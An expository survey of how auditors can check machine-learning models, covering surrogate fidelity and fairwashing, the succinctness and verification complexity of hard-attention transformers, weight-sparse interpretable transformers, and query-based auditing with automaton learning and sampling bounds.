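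*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) applies the method to a classifier for the nodes of a graph. It trains one shallow tree on the classifier's predictions and turns the tree's leaves into a DNF formula for each class. Because the tree learns from these predictions, any disagreement with the classifier is an error in the rules, even if the rules give the true label.

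The usual measure is fidelity, the fraction of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of inputs from agreement on the whole input space. If the original model is itself a tree, a program can check full agreement quickly by comparing leaves. Vidal and colleagues showed that the same check is NP-hard for a tree ensemble, so developers normally report agreement on a sample.

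A surrogate that agrees closely with a model can still differ from it in accuracy. If a network is right for 90% of people and a tree agrees with it for 95%, the tree may be right for anywhere between 85% and 95%. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that a linear surrogate for a network predicting medical insurance costs matched the network closely, with a score of 0.9186, but underperformed on the actual costs. The surrogate may leave out the patterns that justified using a network.

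Developers generally limit the size of the tree in advance. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025), which calls decision trees the most widely used class of surrogate, sets a maximum number of tests. In the experiments in *ReasonX* (2026), trees that imitated a whole model agreed with it more closely as they grew, until the agreement levelled off. Trees that only had to imitate the model near one input were much smaller and still agreed with it closely.

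Even near one input, a decision tree may approximate a more complicated network poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tests surrogates for LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model around it. With ordinary trees, agreement with the network levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. The paper attributes this to splits on single features, which produce steps where the network has curved boundaries. Trees with gradual splits did better, but they are harder to read because an input no longer follows a single path.

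In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that the simplest surrogates don't need to perform as well as the original. They work like toy models in science, which leave out most details to give people a basic idea of how something behaves. He adds that a decision tree can grow too large to do this, and that only user studies can determine when. Such a surrogate may be useful even if it agrees only modestly with the original, but an auditor needs to know what the agreement rate guarantees.

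### Trees from language models

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) attaches a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee to the agreement rate. It examines four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that predict a missing word. The models had to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences saying that someone was born in a certain period and place and had a certain occupation. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 360 sentences, described by 22 yes/no features.

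The guarantee requires at least 80% agreement with 90% confidence. For trees with three tests, Ozaki and colleagues calculate that 124 random sentences are enough if the tree matches the model on all of them. A tree that disagrees with the model on more than 20% of sentences would pass 124 random checks with probability below

0.8^124,

which is about one in a trillion. They put the number of possible trees at 3^22, or about 31 billion, a generous estimate for three tests. The chance that any bad tree passes is therefore at most about 3%, well within the permitted 10%. Larger trees need more checks because there are more of them, and so does a tree that may make some errors on the sample. For 18 tests, the calculated sample is 321 sentences with no errors allowed and 546 with up to 15.

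The trees had between 3 and 18 tests. Trees of every size had less than 20% error for all four models, but this is the error on the samples used to train the trees. Trees with 18 tests matched the entire sample. The most frequent rule predicted "she" for nurses, and occupation mattered more than period or place. These small trees describe only how the models fill one blank in one kind of sentence.

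There are only 360 possible sentences, so Ozaki and colleagues could have queried every one and measured the agreement exactly. The sampling method is more useful when there are too many inputs to try. An 80% guarantee allows the tree to be wrong on up to 72 of the 360 sentences. Only 45 are about nurses, so the guarantee would still hold if the model predicted "he" for every nurse. An auditor has to run the model on those 45 sentences to confirm the rule about nurses.

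### What an agreement rate certifies

High average agreement limits how often two models differ, but not which inputs they differ on. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 400 of them from a minority, and an auditor examines a small tree in place of the bank's network.

| Group | Applicants | Approved by network | Approved by tree | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,600 | 5,760 (60%) | 5,760 (60%) | 0 |
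| Minority | 400 | 60 (15%) | 240 (60%) | 180 |

The tree agrees with the network for 98.2% of applicants, but it approves both groups at the same rate, while the network approves the minority at a quarter of the majority's rate. In general, if two models disagree on a fraction e of all inputs, they can disagree on up to e/g of a group that makes up a fraction g of those inputs. Here, the models disagree on 1.8% of all applicants but on 45% of the minority, which makes up 4% of applicants.

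Someone could choose such a surrogate on purpose. *Fairwashing* (2019) uses the term "fairwashing" for presenting a surrogate that agrees closely with a model but is significantly less unfair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) tested how easy this is on four datasets, with boosted ensembles, neural networks and random forests as the original models. Logistic regression surrogates showed less than half the original's unfairness while agreeing with it on more than 92% of cases for Adult Income, 96% for a marketing dataset, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit defaults. An agreement rate above 90% therefore does not show that a surrogate treats different groups as the model does.

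Measuring agreement separately for each group largely solves this problem for approval rates. If the tree and the network disagree on 2% of minority applicants, their approval rates for that group differ by at most 2 percentage points. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) audits four explanation methods for differences in agreement between groups. But the auditor needs enough cases from each group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants from this bank would include only about 40 from the minority. If the true disagreement rate in that group were 7%, there would still be a more than 5% chance that a sample of 40 contained no disagreements.

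The auditor also has to know which groups to check. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how many test cases a surrogate fits acceptably and flagging the regions where it is unreliable. One natural method for a decision tree is to measure agreement at each leaf, since each leaf covers a definite set of applicants, but this can still miss a smaller group within a leaf.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses stricter criteria than average agreement on outputs. A surrogate's predicted probabilities must have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, and its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's. Another criterion excludes surrogates that match the undisturbed network but depend on mechanisms they don't specify. The first two criteria are averaged over 49 datasets, so a surrogate that meets them could still make large errors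 for a small group.

Checking an approximation cannot certify a claim about every input to a network unless the two agree on all inputs. Suppose an auditor asks whether raising an applicant's income can ever turn an approval into a refusal. A small tree that doesn't test income passes automatically, but the network may refuse some people because they earn more. The tree may have left out income because income affects few decisions. Sufficient reasons have the same problem, since values that fix the tree's output may not fix the network's.

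The auditor can bound how often a higher income causes a refusal, but must measure how often the tree and the network agree on the applicants with raised incomes as well as on the original applicants. If the tree never turns an approval into a refusal when income rises, the network can do so only where it disagrees with the tree before or after the change. If they disagree on 1% of applicants before the change and 3% after, at most 4% are affected. The disagreement rate can be much higher after the change because the altered applicants may look unlike anyone in the original sample.

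A surrogate is more useful for finding a violation than for ruling one out. If the tree approves one applicant and refuses another who differs only in having a higher income, the auditor can run the network on both. If the network also approves the first and refuses the second, the violation is real, however poorly the tree agrees with the network on other inputs.

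## Whether the results carry over to transformers

The size comparisons so far cover models with a fixed list of features, but a transformer reads sequences of any length. For example, a bank might use one to read an applicant's transaction history, which may have ten entries or ten thousand. A decision tree can test only a limited number of entries, so no single tree can check histories of every length for an overdraft. Comparing transformers by succinctness therefore requires formats that also read sequences of any length.

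For models of this kind, an input is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and the function is the set of strings the model accepts. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. It accepts the string if the state after the last symbol is an accepting state. A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time, but its memory is a list of numbers that it updates at each step.

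Linear temporal logic describes strings with "and", "or", "not" and two operators for order, "since" and "until". For example, one formula accepts exactly the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on by requiring that the last symbol is b, every b comes directly after an a, and every a except the first comes directly after a b.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, compare these three formats with an idealized transformer that uses hard attention. Ordinary attention heads average information from many positions, using weights computed by the softmax function. A hard-attention head copies information from only the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, the head takes either the leftmost or the rightmost, depending on the layer. A layer can also limit its heads to earlier positions or to later ones.

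### Counting with attention

A small hard-attention transformer can force every string it accepts to be very long. Bergsträßer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-digit binary counter. Their example accepts only strings of the form

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

where each aᵢ is one of three letters and a short list of rules says which letter may follow which.

At each #, a head limited to earlier positions picks the rightmost earlier #, which marks the end of the previous block. The model then compares the four digits before each #. Adding one to a binary number turns the 1s at its right end into 0s and the 0 just before them into a 1, and leaves the other digits unchanged, so 0011 becomes 0100. The model checks the four places where that 0 could be. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111.

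The accepted strings must contain all 16 numbers, so they have 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With N digits, they have (N + 2) · 2^N symbols. The number of digit comparisons in the model grows only like N². For 20 digits, that is about 400 comparisons and 23 million symbols.

To make the strings longer still, Bergsträßer and colleagues let the counter return to zero as often as needed. The string then describes a grid row by row, and the counter gives each cell's column. A second kind of head gives the highest score to blocks with the same counter value and selects the latest one, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. The model can then enforce rules between neighbouring cells in a column as well as in a row.

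Such rules are enough to make each row record one step of a computation. The computation in the proof counts in binary using 2^N digits, so the grid has at least 2^(2^N) rows. This is 65,536 rows for N = 4, about 1.8 × 10^19 for N = 6 and more than 10^308 for N = 10. The transformer's size is only polynomial in N.

### The size of equivalent models

An automaton that accepts the same strings must have more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols. Otherwise, it would visit some state twice while reading that string, and leaving out the symbols between the two visits would give a shorter accepted string. The automaton therefore needs more than 2^(2^N) states, which is doubly exponential in N.

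A recurrent network whose memory is D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so it is equivalent to an automaton with at most that many states. The network therefore needs at least 2^N bits of memory. A temporal logic formula must also be exponentially large, because any formula has an equivalent automaton that is at most exponentially larger. For small N, the gap between transformers and recurrent networks is much smaller than the gap between transformers and automata. The lower bound on the recurrent network's memory is only 64 bits, or four 16-bit numbers, for N = 6, but it exceeds a trillion bits for N = 40.

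Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent temporal logic formula that is at most exponentially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every number the transformer computes has only polynomially many digits, whatever the input. The formula can therefore list all the values a layer might produce and only has to describe which position each head picks. The best earlier translation could produce doubly exponential formulas. In the other direction, temporal logic formulas translate into hard-attention transformers in polynomial time, so the transformers are strictly more succinct.

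The comparison with automata and recurrent networks is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. An automaton with two states can check whether a string of a's has even length. No hard-attention transformer of this type, whatever its size, can do this for every length, because it gets information about position only from the limits on where its heads can attend. So neither transformers nor automata are at least as succinct as the other by the definition used for trees and forests. When Bergsträßer and colleagues call transformers "doubly exponentially more succinct", they mean that some family of functions has a gap of that size.

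### Does the model accept anything?

The simplest audit query about a string model is emptiness, which is whether the model rejects every string. For example, an auditor might ask whether any transaction history leads to an approval. Equivalence is whether two models accept the same strings. Both questions are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with memory exponential in the size of the input.

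The hardness proof uses a puzzle whose square tiles have a number on each side. The task is to fill a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows so that touching sides match, the outer sides are all 0, and a given tile comes last. Deciding whether this is possible is EXPSPACE-complete. A transformer of polynomial size can check a written-out solution with the two kinds of lookup described above, so it accepts some string exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Testing equivalence is at least as hard as testing emptiness, because a model accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

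Exponential memory is also enough. An algorithm can translate the transformer into a formula of exponential size and then test whether any string satisfies the formula. This test takes memory polynomial in the formula's size.

| Format | Size for the grid with 2^N columns | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-attention transformer | polynomial in N | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic formula | at least exponential | solvable in polynomial memory |
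| Deterministic automaton | at least doubly exponential | solvable in polynomial time |

For an automaton, an algorithm only has to search for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. But as with the tree for the majority function, this doesn't help someone who has the transformer, because the automaton may be far too large to write down.

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for emptiness or equivalence of hard-attention transformers, because both problems are EXPSPACE-hard and some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The NP-hardness results for forests and threshold networks rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

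### Restricted attention, limited length and softmax

The hardness remains if every head attends only to earlier positions and chooses the rightmost when several tie. If every head chooses the leftmost instead, the counter stops working, because a head that searches for an earlier # always finds the first one in the string. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness is then in NEXP, the class of questions where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXP lies within EXPSPACE, and most researchers believe it is smaller. This result is only an upper bound on the difficulty, so it doesn't show that the query is tractable.

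The proof also needs strings of unlimited length, whereas real transformers have a maximum input length. Suppose the maximum is a million symbols. Even if each row of the grid contained only the digits of one number, the grid for N = 4 would take 65,536 × 16 × 6 symbols, or about 6.3 million. For N = 4 and above, the transformer rejects every string it can read, so it is equivalent to a model that always answers "no". The doubly exponential gap disappears, but a smaller one remains. The simple counter with 15 digits accepts a string of 557,056 symbols, so an automaton for it needs more than half a million states, while the transformer needs only a few hundred comparisons.

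Limiting the length also makes emptiness easier, though still not tractable. The problem is then in NP, provided that its size includes the maximum length, because running the model on a string is enough to check that the model accepts it. It is also NP-hard, because a transformer can read the values of n features as a string of 0s and 1s and evaluate a CNF formula on them. It is therefore NP-complete, like the problem of whether a threshold network ever outputs yes, which solvers can often answer in practice. However, with 50,000 possible symbols and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 strings of full length, which is too many to try them all.

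Results for ordinary softmax attention are less complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a proof that hard-attention transformers can express everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, but they leave open whether softmax transformers can be equally compact. They also cite two results by Sälzer and colleagues on the difficulty of verification. The first (2025) shows that verifying fixed-precision transformers that mix soft and hard attention is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP. The second (2026) shows that verifying softmax transformers without position encodings is undecidable if precision is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers the corresponding undecidability result for deciding whether a recurrent network accepts any input (the emptiness problem).

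### What training finds

None of these proofs shows that training produces a transformer containing a large counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such succinct solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

Research on a small programming language called C-RASP gives some idea of what transformers learn. Its basic operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. For example, to check whether square brackets match, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

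*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers can learn the properties of strings that C-RASP can express and apply them to strings longer than those in training. Other researchers conjecture that transformers can't learn any other properties in a way that carries over to longer strings. C-RASP can't express whether the number of a's is even, or whether the last symbol other than e is a b, and the paper states that transformers can't be trained to recognize either property.

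The second of these failures matters for the hardness proof. A hard-attention head can find the last symbol other than e by taking the rightmost match, and the proof uses the same operation to find the latest block with a given column number. It is therefore doubtful that training would produce the models in the proof, at least in a form that works at every length. But considering only learnable models doesn't make auditing easy. Whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string is undecidable, so this query is even harder in general for C-RASP programs than for hard-attention transformers.

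Existing programs may still be easy to check. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and check them with a Lustre model checker. It can test whether a program accepts at least one string, whether two programs are equivalent, and whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. Learning and verification together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The benchmarks are C-RASP programs from earlier research, not models in commercial use. Because the problem is undecidable, no tool can settle every case.

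The tool learns its programs from examples of accepted and rejected strings by making random changes to a program and mostly keeping those that help. It doesn't translate a trained network's weights. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing translations into C-RASP work only for a class of idealized transformers. If a developer used a trained transformer to label the examples, the resulting program would only be a surrogate for that transformer.

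Extracting automata from recurrent networks has a longer history. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published a method that uses queries and counterexamples. In this kind of method, an algorithm runs the network on chosen strings and proposes an automaton that matches the outputs. When it finds a string on which the two disagree, it corrects the automaton, usually by adding states. An exact automaton could need an enormous number of states, since a memory of just ten 16-bit numbers can take 2^160 different values. Extraction can therefore produce a readable result only if the trained network behaves like a much smaller automaton than its memory would allow.

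Exact verification is still mostly impractical for transformers trained in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues contrast transformers with feed-forward networks, for which researchers have built practical verification tools and hold an annual competition.

### Transformers with few connections

A developer can train a transformer whose parts are easier to read, instead of translating a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting most of the weights in each matrix to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

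The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it well. Here, a circuit is a part of the network, not a logical formula made of gates. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron and channel outside it at its average value. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in the ordinary, dense ones.

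The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including these nine, so a person could almost trace the circuit without knowing the task.

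Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a long list would lower the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

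### The cost in capability

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, according to Gao and colleagues. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and consider it infeasible to build interpretable frontier models this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still lists this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

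This is direct evidence that transparency involves a tradeoff, which comparisons on tabular data about applicants mostly failed to find. It doesn't prove a result about succinctness, because the sparse and dense models have similar average accuracy but don't compute the same function, and nobody has shown how the tradeoff worsens as models become more capable. Part of the tradeoff also comes from current training methods and software, which Gao and colleagues expect to improve.

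A less demanding option is to limit how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many connections they have. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its feed-forward part, but only eight can be active at a time. A dense model with an eighth as many of these neurons predicts text equally well. Given short descriptions of the sparse model's neurons, a language model predicted when they would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further predictions, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the result almost fully, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The model is tiny, though, and a larger one might need a different amount of extra width to match a dense model.

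Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix of an existing model by the product of two matrices of mostly zeros, instead of training a sparse model. Finding the best such pair is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic. At equal agreement with the original model, their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those of competing methods. They applied the method to one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights and to all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, errors accumulated and they had to retrain the nonzero values. This is again approximate translation, so the circuits describe the replacement rather than the original model.

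Dense models may also be less tangled than this research assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to re-express a model's activity using a few features at a time.

### Sparse weights and faithful explanations

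Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit as training with few weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image-recognition transformers and retrained the rest. The circuits for individual image classes then had about a third or a ninth as many weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. They had slightly more neurons and other units than before. Circuits in the original model used, on average, 15% of its roughly 74,000 units, which is far too many to read.

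Training a transformer to be sparse gives more of its weights a simple description, but most nonzero weights still lack one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for where this affects predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as correct if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On fresh text, reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

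A small circuit can also misrepresent the model that contains it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, even though learning it would not have helped the model in training. About ten nodes were enough for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

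In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits followed a rule that works on the sentences used in the search but that the full model doesn't use.

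These failures concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori fixed the unused nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. In the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a wrong account of a network leads to a weak guarantee, so the error shows. A wrong circuit can still score well on test sentences, so an auditor has to test each circuit on inputs that the search didn't use.

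## Whether the model class matters to an auditor who can only query

A bank may refuse to hand over its model and only let a regulator submit applications and see the decisions. The regulator then can't run a program on the model's nodes or weights, so it can't directly use the fast audit queries for decision trees. It might still be able to rebuild the model from those decisions and examine the copy. If the regulator wants only one number, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, knowing the model class might also reduce the number of applications it has to submit.

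### Rebuilding an automaton

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes several ways to query a hidden model. In a membership query, the learner submits an input and sees the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and receives either confirmation that it is equivalent to the hidden one or an input on which the two differ. Most auditors can make only membership queries, because answering an equivalence query requires access to the hidden model.

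Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata, L\*, needs both membership and equivalence queries (University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*). Suppose a bank approves applicants with fewer than two late payments in their payment history. Let T stand for an on-time payment and L for a late one.

1. The algorithm queries the empty history, T and L. The bank approves all three, so the algorithm proposes an automaton with one state that always approves.
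2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample LL, which the bank refuses.
3. The algorithm adds L and LL to the histories it tracks and queries each with one more payment. The bank approves both the empty history and L, but one more late payment leads to a refusal only after L. The two histories must therefore belong to different states.
4. The algorithm now describes each history by two answers, the decision on it and the decision after one more late payment. The empty history gives approve and approve, L gives approve and refuse, and LL gives refuse twice.
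5. Each of these histories with one more payment matches one of the three patterns. LT, for example, matches L. The patterns become the states of a new automaton, and a second equivalence query confirms it.

The run takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest equivalent automaton and the length of the counterexamples, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw.

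The notes also explain why membership queries alone can never identify an automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. Knowing a limit on the number of states makes identification possible but not practical. An automaton with 22 states can accept a single string of 20 binary digits and reject everything else. Each query that misses this string rules out at most one of 1,048,576 possibilities.

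An auditor can replace each equivalence query with random tests, but the result is only a surrogate, and if the model accepts just one string, the surrogate would probably miss it.

### Trees and ciphers

Bshouty proved in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) that membership and equivalence queries are also enough to learn decision trees in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the smallest equivalent tree.

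For trees of limited depth, membership queries are enough. Bshouty (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, gives a randomized algorithm for trees of depth at most d on n yes/no features that asks about

2^(2d) + 2^d · n

queries, leaving out smaller factors. For depth 5 and 100 features this is about 4,200, so a regulator could realistically rebuild such a tree and then run any audit query on the copy. For depth 20 it is about a trillion. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, since a tree of depth 20 can also output yes on only one setting of 20 features.

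Under common cryptographic assumptions, more succinct formats can be impossible to learn efficiently even with membership queries. Kearns and Valiant showed that predicting an automaton's answers from random examples alone is as hard as certain cryptographic problems. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) extended the argument to learners who choose their own inputs.

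In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a bit, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The decryption program is a classifier that takes an encrypted text and outputs 0 or 1. An attacker can make labelled examples by encrypting known bits. In a stronger attack, the attacker can also get other texts decrypted, which is equivalent to making membership queries. Some systems remain secure against this attack if problems such as factoring are hard. Anyone who could learn to predict the classifier's output noticeably better than chance would break these systems.

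So no efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains small models of such decryption programs. Angluin and Kharitonov show that these classes include Boolean formulas and threshold networks of a certain constant depth. The proof rules out learning accurate surrogates as well as exact copies, at least for some input distributions.

Decision trees can represent the same decryption programs, because they can represent every yes/no function of a fixed number of features. But the trees must be enormous, or Bshouty's algorithm would break the encryption. The networks are hard to learn because they express these functions so compactly.

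Automata are a clearer example. A union of automata accepts a string if at least one of its members does. Every union has an equivalent single automaton, so the two formats express the same functions. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that unions can be exponentially more succinct, and they prove that unions are hard to learn under the same assumptions. L\*, however, learns single automata in polynomial time.

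The difficulty is computational rather than a lack of information. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) describes how to learn circuits from queries using an oracle that instantly solves NP problems.

### Estimating one difference

To estimate a difference in approval rates, an auditor doesn't have to learn the model. It can submit m randomly chosen applicants from each group and subtract one approval rate from the other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, shows that the estimate is within ε of the true difference with probability at least 1 − δ if

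m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε².

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.0025, or 1,476 applicants per group and 2,952 in total. For a margin of 1 point it gives about 74,000 in total.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's class, size or number of features. The same 2,952 queries are enough for a list of three rules or a transformer, with any kind of input. But the auditor needs to know each applicant's group and to sample from the people the bank actually assesses.

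### When knowing the class saves queries

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes a case where an auditor can do much better. The model is a linear classifier on d numerical features, and each group's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that the auditor knows. If the auditor rescales the features so that a group's distribution has the same spread in every direction, the group's approval rate depends only on which side of the boundary its centre is on and how far it is from the boundary.

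The auditor finds that distance by moving from the centre along one feature at a time and locating the point where the decision flips, halving the interval with each query. If the flips occur at distances m_1, …, m_d, the boundary is at distance

1 / √(1/m_1² + … + 1/m_d²).

If there are two features and the decision flips at 0.75 along one and at 1 along the other, the distance from the centre to the boundary is 0.6. About 72.6% of the group then gets the same decision as its centre.

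The table compares the two methods for 20 features. The last column uses Yan and Zhang's count of the steps in their algorithm.

| Margin of error | Random sampling, 95% confidence | Linear classifier, known Gaussian groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,952 | about 1,000 |
| 1 point | about 74,000 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1 points | about 7.4 million | about 1,400 |

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows like the smaller of d and 1/ε², and Yan and Zhang prove that no method can do better in this setting. The saving depends on strong assumptions. Real incomes and debts aren't Gaussian, and a bank might not accept the many queries that describe invented applicants with extreme values.

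### Answers that come with explanations

A bank may have to explain its decisions as well as report them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much these explanations help an auditor who wants to know whether a feature, such as an applicant's sex, ever affects the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision for at least 1% of pairs, the auditor has at least a 95% chance of detecting this with 299 pairs, whatever the model class.

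For a linear classifier with numerical features, an auditor can find which features matter with one query if the bank also returns the nearest input with the opposite decision. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight, and a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero. This doesn't work for yes/no features. In the linear unit for the hollyhock, the nearest input to 1111 with the opposite output differs only in x1, although all four features matter.

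The type of explanation matters as much as the class. Yadav and colleagues also consider anchors, which describe a region around the input where the decision stays the same. In the worst case, an auditor who receives anchors learns no more about a linear classifier than one who sees only the decisions.

If the bank uses a decision tree and returns the path each applicant follows, the auditor can change one tested value at a time to reach new branches. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes, so the size of the representation determines how many queries the auditor needs. A tree for the majority of 21 features has 1.4 million nodes. In experiments on standard datasets, the average number of queries was considerably lower than the number of nodes.

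Explanations can also help someone rebuild the whole model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) bounds the number of nearest-opposite queries needed to rebuild a tree by roughly the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. With nine thresholds per feature, the bound is about 729 queries for three features and 43 million for eight. Even without explanations, extra detail in the answers makes rebuilding easier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how, in 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted linear models and trees from commercial services, many of which returned confidence values.

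### Capacity and succinctness

The saving for linear classifiers comes from their low capacity, meaning that they can express few functions. Succinctness is a different property, which is how small a class's models of those functions are. Four yes/no features allow 65,536 functions, of which a single linear unit can express only 1,882. Decision trees, random forests and threshold networks can each express all of them, so these three classes have the same capacity however much their models differ in size.

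A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. With four yes/no features, it is 16 for trees, forests and networks, and 5 for linear units. Yan and Zhang prove that, for any class with a VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any margin ε of at most 2.5 points, some distributions and models require on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. For a margin of 1 point, 1/ε² is 10,000, so when d is well above 10,000, no method that must work for every distribution can improve on random sampling by more than a constant factor.

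If a bank says only that it uses a random forest on yes/no features, the regulator has therefore learned nothing about which functions are possible. Succinctness can matter indirectly if the bank also states a size limit. Suppose it says that its forest has 21 trees, each with one test on one of 21 features. There are 84 such trees, counting the four ways to label the leaves, so there are at most 84^21 forests, and the VC dimension is at most 134. This small class includes the majority function. A single decision tree needs 705,432 leaves to compute that function, and trees that large can label any 705,432 inputs in every possible way. A small size limit on a succinct format can therefore rule out many more functions than a limit on tree size that allows the same function.

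Low capacity makes it possible to audit a model with fewer queries, but doesn't provide a practical way to choose them. Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic plan for choosing queries, but show that even approximating the number of queries it needs is intractable under a standard assumption. Their alternative repeatedly trains models of the class, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large.

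*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) measures a predictor's miscalibration by how much a decision-maker could gain by adjusting its predictions. A predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the borrowers given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The paper finds that the number of samples needed to measure miscalibration depends on the capacity of the set of adjustments permitted in the auditor's question, whatever class the predictor belongs to.

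### Guarantees that cover a changed model

A company may change its model after an audit, and the sampling formula gives no guarantee for the new one. Yan and Zhang therefore also study a stronger guarantee, which requires the estimate to hold for every model in the class that gives the same answers on the audited inputs.

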